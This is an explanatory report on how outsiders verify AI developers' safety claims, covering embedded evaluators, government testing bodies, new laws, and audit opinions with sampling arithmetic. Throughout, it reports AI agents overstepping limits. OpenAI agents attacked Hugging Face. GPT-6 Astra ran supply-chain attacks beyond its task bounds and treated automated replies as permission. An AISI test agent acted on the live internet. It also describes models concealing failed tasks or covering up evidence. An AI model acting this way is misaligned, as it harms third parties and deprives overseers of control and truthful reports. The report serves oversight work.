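OpenAI's refusal to attest to a statement is stronger evidence that the statement is false if OpenAI rarely refuses to attest to true ones. Suppose a statement is 80% likely to be true, and OpenAI never attests to false statements. If OpenAI attests to 95% of true statements, a refusal lowers the probability that this one is true to 17%, and the evaluator should probably drop the matter. If OpenAI attests to only half of them, the statement is still 67% likely to be true. Apollo could help readers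 by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, and by describing each refused statement as precisely as its agreement allows. Readers would learn much more from "OpenAI declined to attest to the number of test runs" than from "OpenAI declined one request".

A request for attestation can also put the employee at risk. If only a dozen people are allowed to talk to Apollo, OpenAI may be able to guess who made the remark. Employees have reason to worry about this because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration.

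### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Critics say these terms are far from "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system its staff use every day (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

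Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled hearing auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why there were negotiations at all, given Altman's pledge. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main thing an embedded evaluator should check.

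OpenAI's defence is that access should suit the question. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI also says that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they can use a set process to request an official statement about things they have learned informally. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment it had signed in September.

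The critics are right on the plain meaning of Altman's words. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it had little reason to play down its own programme. OpenAI may still keep the promise, and Transluce expects to return early in 2027 with broader access.

It is harder to say whether scoped access is worse than broad access, because a team with six weeks and a clear question may produce a more useful answer than one that explores a large company without a specific question. To check the concealment milestone, an evaluator needs the test logs, the grader, the right model and someone to explain them. Access to the company's Slack would help but isn't essential.

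The developer has to agree to the scope of an evaluation, so it knows in advance which claims the evaluator will examine. This weakens the deterrent against careless claims. An evaluator with something like an employee's access could look into any claim at any time, which might keep the developer careful about all of them. Access to Slack helps for the same reason, because employees wrote those messages to each other before anyone knew what an evaluator would ask.

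The list of approved employees creates a similar problem. Suppose 100 people worked on the model, ten of them know about the nine failed test runs, and the developer lets an evaluator talk to ten people. If the developer picks those ten at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one knows about the runs. But if it wants to hide the runs, it can pick only people who don't know about them. Apollo's right to suggest names helps a little, though Apollo has to know whom to suggest. A better rule would let the evaluator draw most names at random from a staff list and let the developer object to individuals if it gives a reason.

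### Too much to read

Even evaluators with access to everything need time to read it, and that time can be hard to get. For example, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August. They initially had two days at OpenAI and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

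The investigators had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that good methods for overseeing many AI agents working together didn't yet exist.

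Rough arithmetic shows why they delegated anyway. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. At five minutes per transcript, they could read 2,160. If an incident left 50,000 transcripts, ten of which contained crucial evidence, reading at random would on average turn up fewer than one of the ten. An AI reader that recognised crucial evidence 70% of the time would find seven. If it also raised false alarms on 1% of the rest, the investigators would need about 42 hours to check them. The AI reader would find far more than random reading, but it would still miss three of the ten, and the investigators wouldn't know which.

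The evaluators could measure the AI reader's error rate by adding transcripts whose contents they already knew, or by reading a random sample themselves. Both take time, and they had very little. Readers of an investigation that relied on AI agents should look for such a check, just as they would look for the error rate of a test's grader. Even complete logs may not be enough in future. METR warned on 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as they protect their most critical security systems.

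More time will help. Six Apollo researchers working full time for four months would have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigators. But Apollo has four broad claims to assess and will have much more material to review. The November agreements show what OpenAI has permitted, but Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, so at the end of 2026 it is too early to know what evaluators can find.

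### Can the verifier keep a secret?

Developers are reluctant partly because they worry that evaluators, who often work with several of them, could leak proprietary information to rivals. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR held confidential information from four competitors at once. A thief who broke into METR might learn secrets from several companies without attacking any of them.

METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. At the end of August, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes neither exposed sensitive information. The incidents seem minor, and METR deserves credit for reporting them, but they show that attackers have already taken an interest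 in a verifier. Developers must rely on METR's account of what the attackers reached, much as the public must rely on developers' accounts of their own safeguards.

The embedded arrangements reduce this risk by keeping secrets inside the developer's systems. For example, files that stay on an OpenAI device at OpenAI's premises can't be stolen from METR's office. Anthropic's agreement also separates the six METR employees from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, and its protocols include "cool off periods".

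Each of these precautions weakens the check somewhat. Evaluators who work only on the developer's computers may wonder whether the developer can see which files they open, and so what they suspect. Because METR separates the six employees from the rest of its staff, most of the organisation can't question their reading of the evidence, although METR asks the public to rely on its judgement. METR could give one or two senior colleagues access to the confidential material, on the same terms of secrecy, solely to challenge the team's conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust a couple more people, but outsiders would no longer depend on the judgement of a single team.

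## What can governments see, and what do they tell the public?

Embedded evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. A government can, in principle, go further by requiring a developer to hand over documents, punishing false answers, and giving its testers clearance to read state secrets. But the two best-known government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, have no power to demand anything, so they rely on developers' permission to test models.

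The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What developers share voluntarily

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the American centre since 2024. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what such agreements gave the testers in practice. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave it:

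- prototypes of safeguards that were not public
- "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse
- tests with some protections, and the system that bans suspicious accounts, switched off.

A tester who hasn't read the developer's internal guidance can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the developer meant to allow the answer.

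The two teams met about once a week until August. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI set off so many warnings while developing a successful attack that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is good evidence because AISI had advantages that no real attacker has. However, the public read AISI's opinion in OpenAI's words. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that AISI had received non-public tools and safeguard details,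 then referred readers to the companies' own posts. AISI had also spent months helping to improve the safeguards it was judging.

In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing methods that keep data confidential.

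The agreements allow testing in classified environments, with experts from other agencies. Clearance matters most for claims about weapons. A tester has to know whether a model's answer is correct to judge whether it gives dangerous help, and the correct answers to some questions are state secrets. A private evaluator could mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or miss an answer that is dangerous. But a finding that relies on classified information will usually be classified too, so neither the public nor most of the developer's staff can read it.

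### Two tests the public could read

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security task. It published the results on 28 September 2026. The test ran in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI clarified the limits in the instructions, Astra still occasionally crossed them.

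Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the 29.2% may therefore reflect how Astra interprets a vague answer, which is a different fault from ignoring a clear prohibition. AISI could see how Astra treated these replies only because it had the model's reasoning.

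AISI's result bears on the claim that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, cites evidence for that claim from another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about six per 10,000, while Sol received 73. Both results could be right, because a model may overstep less often in ordinary work but more often in situations that encourage it. A developer that published only the favorable result would give a misleading impression without saying anything false, and AISI's test made that harder.

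The test didn't show the public how the finished product behaves, because it left out the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this activity. AISI said the test's main limitation was that the model might have behaved differently after noticing that its environment was simulated. AISI said only that the same behaviour was "possible" outside a simulation.

On 1 December AISI published a test of a different kind of claim, about what models can do. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had built the network to be hard to attack. AISI disclosed more about the flaws in its test than developers usually do about theirs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and some standard Windows protections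 were disabled. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

The caveats and averages help readers judge the press coverage. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stronger safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. AISI's test neither supports nor refutes this new claim of safety progress. OpenAI had also released the model two weeks before AISI published its findings, so the first customers didn't have them when deciding whether to use it.

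### Who decides what to publish?

AISI publishes under its own name, but it is part of a government department, DSIT, and the Prime Minister saw the December findings before the public did. It also doesn't always publish results that readers can apply to a particular company. In 2025 AISI released a report on two years of testing. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested and that protection varied across companies. A customer choosing between two developers would need to know which was better protected.

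On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. White House officials then told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, but let it continue testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

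The White House had finished its framework for this testing by early August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results, or even name the participants. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". His account confirms that a review took place but doesn't include its findings.

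Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November the administration declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

At least one finding has appeared since June. AISI lists a July assessment, conducted jointly with the American centre, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. Outsiders can't tell whether the White House would have allowed a less flattering comparison, so they should treat this one like a favourable review that a developer chose to release.

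The government also forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without showing its evidence. Five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process that might push customers towards Chinese models, and asked for an unclassified explanation with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). The same format would suit test results, since the government could publish its conclusion and keep the dangerous details in the annex.

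### What the law can demand

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

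A provider that refuses to answer, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false answer on METR's assurance checklist, by contrast, carries no fine. If the hypothetical developer had turnover of €20 billion and, when asked, told the AI Office that it had run its concealment test once rather than ten times, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

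Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering its risks and safeguards, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive material. The Act also requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code. The AI Office could therefore conclude that a claim is weak but be unable to explain fully why. The Commission could still require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

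California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These confidential submissions are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

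SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements resemble METR's tests of scope and justification, except that no outsider routinely compares the redacted and unredacted versions. The retention rule still helps, because if a developer hides something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret, an investigator could later find the original text.

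The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which may be little compared with what a developer earns from a major release. The law would cover the developer's statement about the concealment milestone only if the statement also concerned catastrophic risk.

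SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. A developer could have many agents escape their test environments without having to report it to the state. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

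New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no evidence yet. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the government can get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents on demand, access to models, full reports from signatories | Summaries where necessary, without sensitive material |
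| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of internal risk assessments, incident reports | Frameworks and model reports with explained redactions; anonymous incident summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Published frameworks; reports from the new office |

### Evidence compelled after the event

Governments can also demand evidence after something has gone wrong, but what they get depends heavily on who asks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led dozens of members of Congress on 10 August in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says neither gave the information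 the members had demanded. A letter from members of Congress has no legal force, so Casar could only ask again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can demand a company's internal records, and courts will enforce those demands. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can use a developer's records to check whether it has told consumers that its model is safer than it is. But the law generally shields what the FTC collects through these demands from public records requests, so the public may see none of it unless the agency brings a case, reaches a settlement or issues a report.

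California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many of them may not have been reportable incidents under SB 53's definition.

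OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta claims the true extent of the violations is still unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims.

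A complaint is selective too, since the attorney general has an incentive to include the worst evidence and leave out the rest. Outsiders are still better off hearing from two selective parties with opposite interests than from one. In the disclosure model of Ben-Porath and his co-authors, an opponent with his own evidence reduced the temptation to hide bad results. Bonta can play that role because he can compel evidence. How much of that evidence the public sees will depend on whether the case reaches trial, since a settlement could leave most of OpenAI's records private.

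The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. But California courts can count a violation for each person misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, so the eventual loss is very hard to predict.

### Are governments better verifiers than private evaluators?

A private evaluator may depend on a developer for its next contract. A government doesn't, but it may still have reasons to be lenient. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI even though its budget has benefited greatly from AI investment, much of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

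Where access is voluntary, a government depends on the developer's goodwill, much as METR does. AISI has no regulatory powers, so a developer that dislikes its findings can give it less access next time. A government's other dealings with a developer can also interfere with testing. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with the American centre while that dispute was still in court. A company in such a dispute has good reason to be careful about which weaknesses it shows the government.

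Political control is a more serious problem. In April the White House removed the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Working closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, as some people think, but it would also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration, which wants American companies to dominate AI.

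The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It also says that developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing or its findings are secret.

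OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and resources. OpenAI also wants a single national regime, so its support for a stronger federal role isn't purely a request for tougher scrutiny.

Governments also make mistakes in testing. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an investigation and an account of its security changes. Developers give AISI models with the safeguards off, so they need to know whether AISI can contain those models. When a tester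 reports its own failures, developers and the public have some way to judge whether it can.

### Why people accept secret bank examinations

American bank examiners also keep their findings secret. They rate each bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as its capital, its management and its access to cash, and a bank generally may not reveal its own ratings. Publishing a bad rating could start a run on the bank, and bankers may speak more openly to examiners if what they say stays confidential. But the federal deposit insurer does publish the number of "problem banks" every quarter, without naming them.

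Depositors can accept this secrecy because examiners have the power to act. An examiner can read any of the bank's records, including customer data, which METR can't see at Anthropic. Regulators can order the bank to change its practices, and they publish their formal orders. If the bank still fails, insurance covers most people's deposits.

Because of those powers, outsiders can learn something from a model's release even when the examiner publishes nothing. Suppose an AI regulator checks the concealment milestone before release, and would block the model 80% of the time if the claim were false and never if it were true. If the model is released, an outsider who thought the claim was 60% likely to be true should raise that to 88%, as if a good reviewer had confirmed it. If the regulator would block only 10% of false claims, the outsider should raise it only to 62.5%. The American centre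 can't block a release. Other parts of the government can, but outsiders can learn little from a release because they don't know what standard those parts apply or how much the centre's findings influence them.

Even a supervisor with strong powers may not use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this in April, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Secrecy had hidden both the bank's problems and the supervisors' slowness.

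The EU's system is the closest of these to bank supervision, since the AI Office can demand evidence and the Commission can act on it. The American centre has the secrecy of bank examiners but not their powers. It could still publish quarterly figures, as the deposit insurer does, that wouldn't help an attacker: how many models it tested, how many had a serious problem, and how many of those problems the developer had fixed before release.

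## What would an audit opinion on a safety claim certify?

METR and AISI each choose their own report format, so readers have to work out what each report confirms. Accountants use a standard form called the audit opinion, which is a short signed conclusion. A trained reader can tell from its wording what the auditor examined, how thoroughly, and with what result.

Most opinions concern a company's accounts, but accountants also give them on other matters, such as carbon emissions, under an international standard called ISAE 3000. An opinion on the hypothetical concealment milestone would need:

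- a *defined claim*, which names the model version, the test, the period and the rate
- *criteria*, the rules for judging the claim, such as what counts as concealment and which runs go into the total
- *evidence* that the auditor has gathered or tested
- a written *conclusion* on whether the claim meets the criteria
- a stated *level of assurance*, which tells readers how much confidence the auditor's work supports.

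Criteria are often the weakest part of developers' claims. Under ISAE 3000, criteria should lead different auditors to reasonably consistent judgements. Anthropic's test for its jailbreak goal was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than its bounty findings. That test would probably not qualify, because two competent auditors could disagree about the same jailbreaks. A claim of "very low risk" has the same problem unless the developer says how low.

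An auditor also has to state which claim the opinion covers. In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. As an auditor, METR could have given a favourable opinion on "the risk is very low" and an unfavourable one on "this report shows that the risk is very low". If each opinion stated its claim, a reader who saw only one would know which question METR had answered.

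### How much work lies behind the opinion?

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, and states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the rate is fairly stated". For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less, often little more than questioning staff and checking that the figures are plausible. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is wrong. This wording is accurate, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for a positive finding.

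Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed probability. Suppose auditors confirm 95% of true claims at either level, but also confirm 10% of false claims at reasonable assurance and 50% at limited assurance. An outsider who thought a claim was 60% likely to be true would raise that to 93% after a confirmation with reasonable assurance, but only to 74% after one with limited assurance.

Some accountants' reports give no assurance. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the result of each without drawing a conclusion. For the milestone, the accountant might report opening 50 transcripts, finding no concealment in them, and matching the total in the developer's table to the log. The claim could still be false even if every statement in the report were true, because the agreed checks didn't cover whether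 50 transcripts were enough or whether the log was complete. Such a report works better for narrow facts. OpenAI could have commissioned one to show that it had patched the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found.

The meaning of an opinion that a safeguard is in place also depends on the dates it covers. American accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report, which technology companies commission to reassure customers about security. A *Type 1* report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A *Type 2* report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

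Suppose a developer's monitor was running on 30 June but had been off for two weeks in April. A Type 1 report dated 30 June wouldn't show the gap. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, an auditor who checked 25 randomly chosen days would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the 14 days when the monitor was off. If it had been off for only two days, the chance would be 26%.

Even a Type 2 report might show only that the monitor ran, not that it caught anything, unless the criteria included a detection rate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an attempt to fill this gap. The American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certification that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman, which itself sells AI assurance.

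### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI developers. Auditors at higher levels see more, take less on trust, and can say more about the company as a whole.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper treats this as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were probably close to AAL-1, since METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal systems, which is closer to AAL-2.

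At AAL-3, the auditor would rely on still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, checking would be close to continuous, and the auditor could rule out any company deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon and begin trying out the higher levels.

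A correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. The paper therefore proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

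The proposal draws on existing assessments of AI and on audit practice in older industries. These precedents reasonably support the view that auditors can work with secrets and should say how much they took on trust. They don't show that AAL-2 audits catch more false claims than AAL-1 audits, or how many more. In an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, an auditing agent with white-box tools often did no better than one with good black-box tools, which is a reason not to assume that AAL-2 audits catch more. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers or might sell such audits.

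Researchers could test the AAL scale directly if a cooperative developer mixed false claims with true ones and gave teams of auditors different levels of access. Until someone does this, an AAL indicates the auditor's access and effort, but not the chance that the conclusion is wrong. Even an AAL-4 auditor might be misled if the company was honest but its model behaved differently in tests.

### How many runs would an auditor need?

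For the concealment milestone, the auditor can work out how strong the evidence is. Suppose the auditor draws runs at random from the developer's complete log. If the true concealment rate were 1%, each run would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* runs were all clean would be 0.99ⁿ. At 299 runs this falls just below 5%:

*0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495*

If the auditor finds no concealment in 299 runs, the result gives 95% confidence that the rate of concealment is below 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, a sample with no concealment would turn up at most one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the outsider believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

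A developer might reasonably object that this test is too harsh. A model with a true rate of 0.9% has met the milestone but would get through 299 runs without a concealment only 7% of the time, and even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The auditor can allow a few concealments by drawing more runs, such as one in 473 runs or twelve in about 1,950. With the larger sample, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about four times in five. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because drawing runs until the result looks good is the same mistake a developer makes by rerunning a test until it passes.

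The calculation fails if the developer chooses the runs. Suppose the log holds 10,000 runs and the model concealed a failure in 300 of them, a rate of 3%. An auditor who drew 299 runs at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all 300 failures. If the developer instead supplied 299 of the 9,700 clean runs, the auditor would find no failures.

This can happen even if the developer is honest. It might leave out runs that crashed or that an engineer had marked invalid, and the model may have had more to conceal in those runs than in the others. The auditor therefore needs a list of every run, and should compare it with a record that the testing team doesn't control, such as the computing bill.

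Repeating tasks also weakens the evidence. If the model attempts 30 tasks ten times each and always handles a given task the same way, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent observations. Even if none of them shows concealment, the concealment rate across all such tasks could still be as high as 9.5%.

The grader matters just as much. If it catches only half of all concealments, 299 runs with none detected show only that the true rate is below 2%. The auditor would need 598 runs to support the claim of less than 1%. For a grader that catches a share *r* of concealments, the number is roughly

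*runs needed = 3 ÷ (0.01 × r)*

The auditor can estimate *r* by mixing known concealments, say 50, into the sample. If the grader catches all of them, it probably catches at least 94% of concealments like these, and about 320 runs are enough. The combined confidence then drops to around 90%, since either estimate could be wrong. The planted examples must also be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what the grader has been missing.

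### A sample opinion

An opinion on the milestone might read as follows.

> To the board of the developer: We examined the developer's statement that version 4.2 of its model conceals a failed task in fewer than 1% of runs on a held-out test in June, down from 4% for version 4.1 in January. Under the criteria we used, a concealment is a run in which the model fails the task but tells the user, directly or by implication, that it succeeded, and the rate is concealments divided by all runs, including those that crashed. We obtained the logs of both tests and compared them with the developer's computing bills, which showed no missing runs. We drew 1,950 runs at random from each log, graded them ourselves, and found 78 concealments in January and 9 in June. Our graders caught 49 of 50 further concealments that we had planted. In our opinion, given with reasonable assurance, the developer's statement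 is fairly stated, in all material respects, according to these criteria. This opinion covers version 4.2 on this test, with the safeguards and settings listed in the appendix, and lapses if the developer changes any of them. It does not cover the model's behaviour in real use, or how often the model is honest once it has failed.

Nine concealments in 1,950 runs imply with 95% confidence that the June rate was below about 0.8%, or below 0.9% after a cautious allowance for concealments the graders missed. The developer could publish the whole opinion without revealing a test task or anything useful to a competitor.

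If the developer had deleted the January transcripts, the auditor could still confirm the June figure but would have to *qualify* the opinion, which means giving it with a stated exception.

> *Qualified opinion (reasonable assurance).* The developer no longer holds the January transcripts, so we could not test the earlier rate of 4%. In our opinion, except for that figure, the developer's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects, according to these criteria.

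Readers can easily skip the exception, and a press officer might quote only the words after it. Without the January figure, however, readers know that the model's rate is low but not whether it has improved, so the auditor has confirmed a safety claim but not any progress.

Auditors have two stronger responses. If the June log were incomplete, the auditor could *disclaim* an opinion, which means declining to give one for lack of evidence. If the auditor had found 40 concealments in the June sample, it should give an *adverse* opinion, meaning that the claim is wrong. A developer that paid for the audit voluntarily could try to withhold either result, so publication rules matter as much as auditing rules.

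### What laws and agreements require

Illinois is the only American state that requires audits of frontier developers. California's and New York's frontier laws do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois law, SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

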